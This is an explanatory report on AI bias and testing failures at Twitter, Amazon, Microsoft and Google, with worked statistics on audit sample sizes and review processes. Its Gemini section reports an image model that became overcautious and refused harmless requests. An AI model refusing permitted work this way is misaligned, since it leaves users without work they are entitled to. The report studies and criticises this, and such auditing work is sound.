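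This was a sensible design, close to the choice the software would make in use. But Twitter did not publish the test at the time, which it later called an oversight, and its 2020 description doesn't include the counts. *Critique on “Image Cropping on Twitter”*, a review by the outside researcher Prabhu, points out that the firm also never named the photographs it used. Twitter didn't say how uneven a result had to be to count as bias, so outsiders can't tell whether the test could have blocked the launch.

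### What users noticed

On a Friday night in September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, was tweeting about how the video-call service Zoom kept erasing a Black colleague's head. He posted a picture of the two of them, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its ‘racist’ image cropping algorithm*.

Other users began to experiment. The programmer Tony Arcieri posted tall pictures containing Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell, and the preview showed McConnell wherever he was placed. Changing the colour of their ties made no difference, according to *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* (Höppner, 2020). Obama appeared only when Arcieri inverted the colours of the whole picture.

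Individual pictures can't show whether the cropping was biased, though. The German broadcaster DW, Höppner's employer, tried a Black and a white footballer, then Will Smith and Tom Cruise, and the preview hid the white man both times. Vinay Prabhu, who later wrote the critique, tried 92 pairs of standardised photographs, and the software picked the Black face in 52 of them, Gizmodo Australia reported. He told VentureBeat he was afraid people would use this result as proof that the algorithm wasn't racist. The result doesn't prove that. Choosing at random would give a split at least this uneven about one time in four, and 92 pairs are usually too few to detect a modest preference in either direction.

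The complaints reached senior executives within days. Parag Agrawal, the chief technology officer, welcomed public testing, and Dantley Davis, the chief design officer, tweeted that Twitter should stop cropping pictures altogether. An earlier warning seems to have had less effect. According to Lighthouse3, Anima Anandkumar, a professor, complained in 2019 about previews that showed women's chests instead of their faces. Nothing public shows whether anyone with authority at Twitter saw her complaint. Refinery29's *Twitter Users Call Out Racial Bias In The Platform’s Photo Preview Generator* (2020) reported that Twitter said it had not known about the racial problem.

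### The second study

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, known as META (unrelated to Facebook's parent company), then spent four months on a larger study, which Yee and colleagues published. The team used 4,073 photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records people's gender and ethnic group. Four groups were large enough to use: 1,348 Black men, 621 Black women, 606 white men and 213 white women.

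For each of the six possible pairings, the researchers drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which person had the higher saliency score. They did this 10,000 times per pairing, compared with 200 before launch.

The researchers judged the results by demographic parity, a standard under which a system should choose members of each group at the same rate, here a 50–50 split. Since results are rarely exactly even, they divided the lower rate by the higher and counted the system as unfair if the ratio was at or below 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is a tolerance the tester chooses. A split of 54 to 46, for example, has a ratio of about 0.85, which fails if *ε* is 0.1 and passes if *ε* is 0.2.

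Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported an 8% difference from parity in favour of women over men and a 4% difference in favour of white over Black people. These percentages are measured from an even 50–50 split, so 4% means 54 to 46. The table gives each split and this report's calculation of how well a test with 200 trials would detect it.

| Group the software favoured | Split | Chance that 200 trials detect it | Trials needed for an 80% chance |
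|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 58–42 | 62% | 300 |
| White over Black people | 54–46 | 20% | 1,200 |
| White over Black women | 57–43 | 51% | 400 |
| White over Black men | 52–48 | 9% | 4,900 |
| White women over Black men | 63.5–36.5 | 97% | 105 |

Twitter's announcement left out the last and largest of these differences, which is in the paper.

The researchers give a margin of error of plus or minus one percentage point, which covers only chance variation in drawing pairs from their own collection. Their 10,000 draws used photographs of 213 white women about 47 times each, so a different set of celebrities could easily change the result by more than a point.

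### What 200 trials could show

Suppose a cropping system picks the white face over the Black face 54% of the time. In 200 trials, it should pick the white face about 108 times. A perfectly fair system would produce a result at least that uneven 29% of the time, so 108 would not worry most testers. By the usual convention, a tester reports bias only if a fair system would produce such an uneven result less than 5% of the time. The standard deviation for a fair system is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1 picks, and 1.96 times that is about 14, so one group has to be picked at least 114 times. A system that picks the white face 54% of the time would reach that threshold in only about one test in five, so the tester would find "no evidence of bias" about four times in five.

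These calculations assume independent trials. If the testers reused a few faces, they would have learned less from 200 trials than the calculations imply. Twitter may also have used a different convention.

A test that finds no bias is good evidence of no bias only if it would probably have detected any that existed. Even if Twitter's testers had counted exactly 100 wins for each group, the 95% confidence interval for each group's share of wins would have run from 43% to 57%. They could then have told their managers that the software probably favoured neither group by more than 57 to 43. That would have been much less reassuring than "no bias", and somebody might have asked whether it was good enough. Running more trials by computer would have taken little effort, although the team might have needed more photographs.

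A better choice of groups would have helped even more. The pre-launch test, as Twitter describes it, compared races and sexes separately. Audits of face analysis had the same weakness until Buolamwini and Gebru examined the two together. If Twitter had compared white women with Black men, and the software had behaved as it did in the later study, 200 trials would almost certainly have been enough to detect the bias.

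But the small sample is probably not the whole explanation. The same 200 trials had a better-than-even chance of detecting the preference for women. Yee and colleagues also mention a preliminary result in which the software favoured Asian over white faces by 60 to 40, which 200 trials would detect about four times in five. The chance of missing all three differences (white–Black, male–female and white–Asian) is roughly 0.80 × 0.38 × 0.19, or 6%. It seems more likely that the pre-launch photographs differed in some way that mattered, the model changed, or Twitter tolerated larger differences.

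Some evidence supports the first of these. When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining them, the preference for white over Black men reversed and the preference for white over Black women shrank. The preference for women over men remained. Their tentative explanation is contrast. Most of the celebrity photographs have dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out, while Prabhu's 92 pairs had plain white backgrounds and the results leaned slightly the other way. If this is right, Twitter could have run 10,000 trials on faces with white backgrounds and still missed the problem that users found, or even reported the opposite one.

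### Crops of women's bodies

Yee and colleagues also examined the complaint that the software cropped photographs to focus on women's bodies, which users had described as an algorithmic "male gaze". They picked 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, all of them fairly tall images with more than one salient area. In each set, no more than three previews centred on something other than the head. Those previews centred on details such as the number on a sports shirt, in photographs of men as well as women. Twitter concluded that it had no evidence of "objectification bias".

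The lack of evidence is again weak reassurance, because three in 100 is compatible with a true rate of more than 8%, and the test photographs were not the kind that users had complained about. Many of the photographs in the complaints came from red-carpet events, where celebrities pose in front of a wall of logos. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* (Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane) examined 336 full-length photographs of women at such events. Twitter's software cropped 138 of them, or 41%, to the body. The rate varied from 19% to 79% between albums.

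Both studies found the same cause. The software tended to crop around text and logos, which on a red carpet are often level with a woman's chest or hips. The outside study included no men, so it can't show that women fared worse. But a woman whose head is cropped out of a picture on Twitter has much the same reason to object even if a logo caused the crop. The fault was also avoidable, since Apple's software kept the face in all 336 pictures and Google's cut off part of the face in only three.

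Prabhu criticises Twitter for testing its cropping on celebrity portraits when users had already collected hundreds of bad crops and posted them on the service. To check whether a complaint is justified, a team should surely start with the pictures in the complaint.

### Dropping the crop

Twitter largely stopped using the model rather than trying to repair it. In October 2020 it promised to give people more control, and in March 2021 it began testing full-size pictures with a small group of users. It extended them to everyone on its mobile apps in May. The website followed on November 10, according to Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too*, almost 14 months after Madland's tweet. Users could now preview their pictures before posting. Very long or wide pictures remained awkward, and tweets embedded in other websites still had cropped images.

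This fix was more complete than Google's block on the word "gorilla", because Twitter no longer had to choose between faces once it showed the whole picture.

Yee and colleagues argue that Twitter should have dropped automatic cropping even if the software had treated every group equally. A program that chose between two faces at random would satisfy demographic parity, but it would still cut someone out of the picture without giving that person or the poster any say. The meaning of a crop also depends on context that the software doesn't have. Cutting the darker-skinned person out of a picture of two software engineers has a different effect from cutting them out of a picture of two criminals, but a parity test counts both crops the same way.

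The researchers compared several alternatives. The software could choose among the salient points at random, which would reduce argmax bias but make previews unpredictable. It could offer users a few crops to pick from, or let them mark the centre themselves, which would give them control but add work to every picture. Showing the full image requires no model or effort from users, and it suits most photographs.

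I find this argument convincing for a social network, where people post pictures of themselves and have an opinion about how they should look. It is less convincing for software that makes thumbnails for an archive of a million images, where nobody would choose the crops by hand. The researchers accept that automatic cropping may be suitable where the audience is smaller and the content less sensitive.

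### Was the effect too small to matter?

Twitter's users arguably overreacted to a small flaw. A split of 54 to 46 is close to even, and a viewer could undo the crop with one click. Many previews involved no choice between two people, and nobody lost a job or went to prison because of the software.

But some differences were larger than the average, such as the 63.5 to 36.5 split between white women and Black men. The size of the effect also depends heavily on layout. Prabhu and colleagues put faces from a standard academic collection into the same tall format as Arcieri's picture of Obama and McConnell, with 500 images for each pairing. The cropping tool favored white women over Black women by 409 to 91 and over Black men by 448 to 52, but split almost evenly between Black women and white men, at 256 to 244. The researchers warn against relying on these numbers, because a change in the proportions,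 lighting or background could alter them drastically. The same warning applies to the 54–46 split, which comes from one way of joining photographs from one celebrity collection.

Twitter's scale also matters, because about 200 million people used it every day. If the software chose between a white and a Black face in a million previews, a 54–46 split would mean it showed 80,000 more white faces than Black ones.

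These points show that the harm is larger than the headline figure suggests, though still modest compared with a wrongful arrest or a rejected job application. The objection is weaker as a defence of Twitter's review. A firm may measure a small preference and accept it, but Twitter launched the software without knowing whether the preference was small. Its test could easily have missed one much larger than 54 to 46.

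### Paying outsiders to look for bias

Kyra Yee, the lead researcher, thought her team's paper was good but limited, partly because it reduced race to Black and white. She told Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that she wanted a way for people to report problems the team had not thought of. The team's director, Rumman Chowdhury, proposed a bias bounty, which would pay outsiders for finding bias, just as technology firms have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws.

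Agrawal approved the idea, and the team had about four weeks to arrange it. Lawyers and security staff also had to agree. Jutta Williams, the team's product lead, found it helped to remind people that the chief technology officer was in favour. The cropping code was already public, which reduced worries about trade secrets.

The contest ran from July 30 to August 6, 2021. Entrants received the model and the cropping code and submitted their own assessments for prizes of $500 to $3,500. The team had to write a scoring guide because people disagree about what counts as harm, whereas a security flaw either lets an attacker in or doesn't. The guide's point values varied by type of harm, and it rewarded entrants for explaining who would suffer and why.

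About 30 entries arrived, most of them in the last few hours. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the winners:

- Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize. He altered faces and compared the scores, and found that the model tended to prefer younger, slimmer, more feminine and lighter-skinned versions.
- The second-placed entry found that the software rarely chose people with white hair in group pictures. It also examined pictures of people with disabilities, and Tech Brew reports that the software seldom picked people in wheelchairs.
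- The third found a preference for English over Arabic script in memes.
- Other prizes went to an entry on emojis, in which the model preferred lighter skin, and to one showing that a simple border around a picture could prevent the crop.

Of these harms, Twitter's two tests covered only the preferences for lighter skin and for women. *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, an outside paper, added social class, finding that the software favoured cheaper rooms but more expensive objects. Outsiders with different interests thought of more possible harms than a small team did. Some of the successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

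Bounties can miss harms too. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised the scoring guide but objected that it gave extra points for harms that affect more people. This discourages entrants from studying small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harm. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* criticized Twitter for giving the five winners only $7,000 in total, and for opening up a relatively unimportant algorithm that anyone could already test by posting pictures. Twitter did not open up the algorithms that order people's feeds and match users with advertisements. By then it had also stopped cropping most pictures on its mobile apps, so it had little to lose from the findings.

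Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme, and Twitter planned to use the scoring guide in its internal risk assessments. Before Elon Musk's purchase of the company closed in October 2022, the team hurried to publish its remaining studies, fearing that he would cut the team. About a week after he took charge, Twitter dismissed all but one member of the team, according to former employees whom *Wired* interviewed and Business Insider quoted. Gizmodo reported that Chowdhury posted a picture that appeared to show her locked out of her work email.

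## Amazon's hiring model and Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews: harms caught inside

In 2014 Amazon began building software to find and rank job applicants. By 2015 the firm had realised that the software marked women down for developer jobs and other technical posts. Amazon's own machine-learning specialists found this fault, whereas users exposed those in Google Photos and Twitter's cropping. Dastin (2018) reported it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people familiar with the project.

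### How the model learned to prefer men

The software gave each candidate one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. One of Dastin's sources said the company wanted to feed in 100 CVs, get the best five back and hire those people. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built 500 models, each for a particular job and location. It trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs.

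Amazon had received those CVs over ten years, mostly from men. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". They penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

A shortage of women's CVs doesn't by itself create such a penalty. If a firm has few female applicants but hires the same share of them as of men, a model that predicts who gets hired won't become more accurate by penalising the word "women's". The penalty appears if the firm hired a smaller share of women, or if the model gives higher scores to applicants who resemble past ones. Dastin does not report exactly what Amazon's models predicted. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for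 the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman attributes the penalty to resemblance, arguing that software that looks for CVs like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

Even a small penalty matters when a firm selects only the top few candidates. Suppose men's and women's scores have the same bell-shaped spread, but the average woman scores 0.3 standard deviations below the average man. A cut-off that lets through 5% of men lets through only 2.6% of women.

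### Proxies

Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways. A model can do this through proxies, which are features that stand in for a protected trait such as sex or race.

Imagine a firm with 1,000 past applicants, 800 men and 200 women, all equally able. It hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women. The firm trains a model to predict who gets hired and removes everyone's sex from the data, but leaves in their hobbies. Eighty of the women and 20 of the men mention netball, which made no difference to anyone's chances:

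- Of the 100 netball players, the firm hired 8 women and 4 men, or 12%.
- Of the other 900 applicants, it hired 12 women and 156 men, or about 19%.

The model therefore marks down netball players, four-fifths of whom are women. The firm can delete the word "netball", but women's CVs will differ from men's in other ways.

Proxies can also reveal gender in combination. Suppose five ordinary terms are each twice as common on women's CVs as on men's, and occur independently of one another. Among these applicants, the odds that a given person is a woman are 1 to 4. Each term doubles those odds, so they rise to 8 to 1 for someone who uses all five. An engineer reading the list might not find any of the five suspicious, and nobody could check 50,000 terms across 500 models this way.

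Subgroup testing of the finished model can show that a bias remains even if nobody knows which terms cause it. But for this test the firm needs a fair measure of who is qualified, and its past hiring decisions may not be one. Dastin doesn't report whether Amazon ran this kind of test after its edits.

### Why the project ended, and who had used it

Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope for the project. Besides being biased, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were close to random. Because the tool did not work, outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon would have abandoned one that picked excellent engineers but still marked women down.

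It is also unclear whether the tool affected real applicants. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". It did not elaborate, nor did it dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

Both accounts could be true if recruiters used the tool to find people to approach and then judged them by other means. But a woman the tool ranked too low might never have been approached. Goodman told Reuters that suing an employer over automated hiring could be very hard because applicants might never know it was used. If recruiters did look at the tool's rankings, it was already in use outside the development team, and Amazon may have caught the harm after it had begun.

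Amazon kept a much reduced version of the hiring model for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. One source said a new team in Edinburgh was going to try automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

### How Microsoft reviews a sensitive use

Amazon's discovery depended on specialists who happened to look. Microsoft has a standing procedure for finding risky projects, which began in 2018 under its Aether Committee, an internal group of researchers, engineers and policy experts. The Office of Responsible AI has run it since 2019. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a project is a "sensitive use" if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

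- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as software that prioritises access to healthcare does;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty workplace safety alarm might;
- restrict human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

The product team has to recognise that its project counts as a sensitive use. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, the 2022 version of the firm's rulebook, requires teams to answer questions about sensitive uses in the impact assessment and report any that apply to the Office of Responsible AI. They must check again at least once a year, since customers may find new uses for an old product.

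Microsoft's undated training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* follows one case through an earlier form of the process. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A Microsoft employee entered all three uses in a central reporting tool, which sent them to the local "champion". The champion and the Office of Responsible AI gathered facts from the sales team and the customer, looked for precedents, and then passed all three uses to a working group of the Aether Committee. A harder case could have gone to the full committee and then to the firm's senior leadership.

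The working group refused to support using the system in traffic stops. It judged that neither the technology nor the safeguards around it were mature enough to prevent serious harm, such as a wrongful arrest, when the software made a mistake. It allowed a trial of the two prison uses on the condition that people stayed in control and that the customer trained its staff, reported back, and returned to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. The customer dropped the traffic-stop use.

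A rough calculation shows why the same software could be acceptable in one place and not in another. If police scan 10,000 drivers, one of whom is on a wanted list, and the software wrongly matches 0.3% of the others to someone on the list, police get about 30 false matches and at most one correct one. An officer at the roadside has to decide quickly whether a match is correct. In a prison, the lighting is better and staff already know who is inside, so they can correct errors more easily.

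Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a 2023 policy paper, also describes how the company turned down a California police department that wanted live face recognition on body and dashboard cameras. It may be the same customer. These are strong examples of review because Microsoft gave up business before anyone was hurt. However, the police could still go to another supplier.

### Conditions on a synthetic voice

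Reviewers can also approve a product with conditions. Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice that sounds nearly identical to a real person's, so the obvious danger is impersonation. Companies such as AT&T have used the product, and people about to lose their voice through illness can "bank" it for later.

Microsoft requires potential customers for its voice-cloning service to apply for access and state a purpose that fits its list of acceptable uses, so a fraudster who wants to imitate a victim's relative and ask for money would have to lie. He would also need the relative's consent, and technical controls are meant to ensure that the speaker takes an active part in creating the voice, so a recording of a voicemail greeting should not be enough. Each control can fail, but the fraudster has to get past all of them, while someone banking their own voice can meet the conditions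 fairly easily.

Microsoft reviewed the product several times as it became more widely available, which was sensible because a control that works for ten carefully chosen customers may not work for thousands. The firm's description of the controls includes no figures on rejected applications or later misuse, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work. They also do nothing about voice-cloning software from other firms.

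Recent reviews have led to similar conditions. For Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, the product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two main dangers: answers without credible sources, and answers that failed to account for something the user had not mentioned. The team designed the assistant to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it, along with members of the public. In May 2026 Microsoft released it only to selected American adults, the population it had studied in its user research. Copilot Cowork, the assistant that sends emails, asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. It also refuses to assess individual employees' performance.

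### Speech recognition that worked worse for Black speakers

A sensitive-use review starts with a product's purpose, so it can miss a general tool whose purpose sounds harmless. Speech-to-text software may be one such tool. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by clip length and the speaker's age and sex.

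They compared each machine transcript with a human one and calculated the word error rate, (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*, where *S* is the number of words the software got wrong, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added and *N* the number the person said. If someone says 20 words and the software gets three wrong, drops one and adds one, the rate is 5/20, or 0.25.

Microsoft's system was the most accurate of the five, but its error rate was 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers. The averages for all five systems were 0.35 and 0.19. On average, 23% of the clips from Black speakers had an error rate above 0.5, which makes a transcript close to useless, compared with 1.6% of the clips from white speakers.

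The researchers then looked for the cause of the gap. The systems' vocabularies covered 98–99% of the words each group used, so missing words could not explain it. The researchers could not inspect the firms' language models, which predict the next word, but three public language models predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers'. The gap was also just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. The remaining explanation was the acoustic models, which interpret the sounds. The researchers recommended training them on more African American speech.

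The Black and white speakers came from separate interview projects in different parts of the country, so differences in recording might account for some of the gap. The results for the Black speakers, whose interviews all came from the same collection, suggest that dialect mattered more. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest features of African American Vernacular English, and their median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. Black speakers in Princeville, North Carolina, used the most features, and their median error rate was 0.38.

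Errors like these can do serious damage. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers* notes that employers use speech recognition to screen job interviews, courts use it to help transcribe hearings, and people who can't use their hands need it to operate a computer. Job screening and court transcription could affect someone's life opportunities or legal status, which is Microsoft's first criterion for a sensitive use.

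In response to the study, Microsoft consulted a sociolinguist, collected more speech data and involved outside experts and people from diverse communities. It also used the lessons in its 2022 rulebook, which requires teams to identify groups that might get worse service, including combinations such as Black men, and to set targets for the lowest acceptable performance and the largest acceptable difference between groups. Missing a target doesn't automatically stop a release, but the team has to reconsider the design, document any "justifiable factors", such as background noise, and tell customers about the gaps that remain. Microsoft's account of its response includes no new error rates, so it does not show how far the gap closed.

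### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

The other miss involved Copilot Designer, a public Microsoft tool that makes pictures from written prompts and used DALL-E 3, a model from Microsoft's partner OpenAI. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, became concerned about the tool in late 2023. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Microsoft first advised him to take his findings to OpenAI, and he did. In December he posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Jones says a manager told him that the legal department demanded he delete it, and he reluctantly did.

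In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general about weaknesses that he said let people get around the safeguards. Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated and that his techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products. It added that he should have used its internal reporting channels before going public.

In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, and to Microsoft's board. This time he emphasised that the tool could add harmful content when the request was harmless. The prompt "car accident", for example, sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman. Microsoft's January answer did not address this fault, because a user who types "car accident" is not trying to bypass anything. A team that tests only how well its filters resist attack could miss the problem.

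Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter to the FTC* reported that Jones had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and had told the regulator that the firm refused. Within days of the March letters, Microsoft blocked several prompts that had produced disturbing pictures, including "pro choice" and "four twenty", and the tool began rejecting requests for pictures of children with assault rifles. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that the tool could still produce violent car crash scenes. As with Google's block on "gorilla", blocking a few words did not correct the model's behaviour with other prompts.

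Jones's published examples don't give a rate, so outsiders can't check how often harmless prompts went wrong. But Microsoft probably could have done more at a reasonable cost. Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT, which also made pictures with DALL-E, had safeguards that already dealt with many of the same problems. According to AIWI's case study *Shane Jones*, Microsoft updated some safety features but never took the tool off the market, and Jones stayed at the firm. In the year to mid-2026, Microsoft revised its whistleblower policy, partly to cover concerns about AI.

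### What the catches have in common

Most of the successful reviews took place early. Microsoft refused the traffic-stop request before building anything for it, and Amazon's specialists found the bias about a year into the project. Speech-to-text and Copilot Designer were already on the market when people raised concerns about them.

A named reviewer also helps. In the police case, a champion had the job of investigating the case and passing it on. Jones found a fault that lay partly in another firm's model and partly in Microsoft's filters, and Microsoft initially sent him to the other firm. A named reviewer isn't essential, though, since at Amazon the people who built the system found the problem themselves.

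In the police case and at Amazon, someone had the power to stop the project and used it, but neither company lost much by stopping. Amazon lost the work of about a dozen people on a tool that hardly worked, and Microsoft lost part of one contract. Withdrawing Copilot Designer would have meant removing a public product while Microsoft was under commercial pressure to compete in image generation. These cases therefore can't show whether reviewers with the power to refuse would use it when their company had much more to lose. A firm that cancelled a popular and profitable product because of a review would provide much better evidence.

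Early review is valuable partly because a company can still easily stop the project. It can't replace testing the finished product, though, because someone reading a description of an image generator is unlikely to guess what it will produce from the words "car accident".

### Why the number of reviews is a poor measure

Microsoft processed more than 450 sensitive-use cases between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 38 a month, up from about 14 a month in the year to May 2023. It has processed more than 1,900 since 2019. Over 30% of the 2025–26 cases involved software agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom projects for customers. In its section on these reviews, Microsoft does not report how many led to a refusal, how many changed a product or how many found a harm.

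The number of reviews depends on how many projects a firm starts, how broadly it defines a sensitive use and how well it trains employees to report one, so it can rise without the firm catching more harms. Suppose a firm reviews 100 projects and finds 20 serious harms. The next year it broadens the definition and reviews 300, but the extra 200 are harmless, so it again finds 20. If the firm hasn't hired more reviewers, each project gets a third as much attention, and the reviewers may start to miss harms.

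Counting reviews can also make a good process look worse than it is. A salesperson who remembers that Microsoft refused the traffic-stop deal may never propose a similar one, and the count would miss the harm this prevented.

Publishing the number of refusals and changes would help, but a firm also needs to estimate what its reviewers miss. One way is to have two teams review the same products separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 15 are probably about half of all the faults, or about 30 in total. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because a fault that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other too. If neither team tests the software on African American speech, for example, both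 will miss the same errors.

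## Google's Gemini images and AI Overviews: tested products that failed in public

In February 2024 Google launched an image generator in Gemini, its chatbot app. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon found it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and appeared to refuse to draw white people. That May, Google began putting AI-written answers above its search results for everyone in the US, and users soon shared one that suggested eating rocks. Google had tuned the image generator to avoid the known faults of earlier ones and had tested the search answers extensively.

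### A correction applied to the wrong requests

Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because a user who asks for "football players" may want to see several ethnicities. The tuning did not account for requests where a range makes no sense, such as people in a particular historical setting. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

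A firm can create the first fault while its test results improve. Suppose, for example, that a picture counts as unsuitable if everyone in it looks alike when the prompt didn't specify their appearance, or if the people don't match the appearance the prompt did specify.

| Kind of prompt | Share of requests | Unsuitable before the correction | Unsuitable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, such as "a doctor" | 90% | 40% | 5% |
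| Specific, such as "a Viking in the year 900" | 10% | 2% | 60% |
| All prompts | 100% | 36.2% | 10.5% |

A team that tests only open prompts sees the error rate fall from 40% to 5% and has good reason to launch. Even a test set that matches real requests shows a large improvement, although errors on specific prompts have become thirty times as common. To catch that increase, the team needs a separate set of prompts on which the correction should change nothing, and such a set is easy to write once someone thinks of it.

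The team also has to test for needless refusals by trying harmless prompts that look a little like dangerous ones, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up of dangerous prompts. Raghavan wrote that the excessive caution developed "over time". If some of it developed after launch, only repeated tests of the live product could have caught it. He did not describe Google's pre-launch tests or say whether anyone inside the firm had seen either fault.

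Within days of the pictures spreading, Google stopped Gemini from generating people. It did so on February 22, about three weeks after the launch, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and Raghavan's explanation followed the next day. In a note to staff, reported by NPR and carried by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the errors "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes, evaluations and red teaming. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back. Google later restored it, but Raghavan had not said what standard the new version would have to meet, so outsiders could not judge whether it had met one.

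### Rocks, glue and data voids

AI Overviews launched less than three months after Pichai's note. The feature combines Google's ordinary search ranking with a customised language model, which writes a short answer with links. Google designed it to state only what top web results support, which should protect users from invented facts. In Google's *AI Overviews: About last week*, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained what had gone wrong.

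Almost no one had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the AI Overview's answer went viral. Few web pages discuss the question seriously, which is known as a data void. A maker of geological software had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the overview repeated its claims as fact. Jokes on discussion forums caused other errors, including the advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In a few cases, the system misinterpreted an ordinary web page.

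The rocks answer would have passed a check that only compared the overview with its source, because the overview reported the satire accurately.

Google had red-teamed the feature, tried it on samples of typical queries and tested it on a share of real search traffic. Reid said that it was about as accurate as featured snippets, the web extracts that Google shows in search results, but she gave no error rate. Typical queries are unlikely to reveal data voids. Red-teamers could have found the general fault without guessing the question about rocks, for example by turning headlines from satirical websites into searches.

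Google made more than a dozen technical changes to AI Overviews. It got better at detecting nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire, and relied less on forum posts where they could mislead. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query and tightened the rules for health questions. These changes are a better fix than Google Photos' block on the word "gorilla" because they apply to whole classes of query, including queries nobody has tried yet.

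Reid also said that many of the screenshots were fake. She wrote that Google had never shown the overviews people were sharing about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, and she encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. This is a weak check, because the feature can give different answers to the same query and Google was changing it that week. Her claim is plausible, since screenshots are easy to fake, but outsiders could not verify it because only Google's logs could show whether a particular answer had appeared.

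She reported that Google had found a policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure covers only content that breaks Google's rules, such as harmful or obscene material, so it excludes most wrong answers. It also excludes any violations that Google did not find.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a product fails on a share *p* of queries, and testers pick *n* queries at random from those that users will send. The chance that every test comes back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

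(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with 1 billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 per million | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 300 per million | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 |
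| 21 million | 1 in 7 million | about 140 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the tests can't show that it is. Engineers call a system that works 99.999% of the time "five nines" reliable, and by this rule they need 300,000 tests without a failure to demonstrate it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, argues that running that many tests is too expensive for most developers of language models.

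The rule doesn't hold when the test queries differ from the real ones. If 1% of real queries are odd, like the question about rocks, and the product gets a fifth of those wrong and no others, it fails on 2,000 queries per million. A test of 10,000 ordinary queries would find no failures, and the rule would give an upper limit of 300 per million, less than a sixth of the true rate. A random sample of 10,000 real queries would include about 100 odd ones and produce about 20 failures.

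Even a random sample of searches goes out of date. After the first screenshots of AI Overviews spread, Google saw new nonsensical searches that seemed designed to provoke more errors. A test set of 10,000 searches also covers less than its size suggests if they are all rewordings of the same 100 questions.

A staged release helps because it tests the new version on many real queries. If a firm sends 1% of a billion daily queries to the new version, that version answers 10 million a day. One day with no observed failures would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.3 per million.

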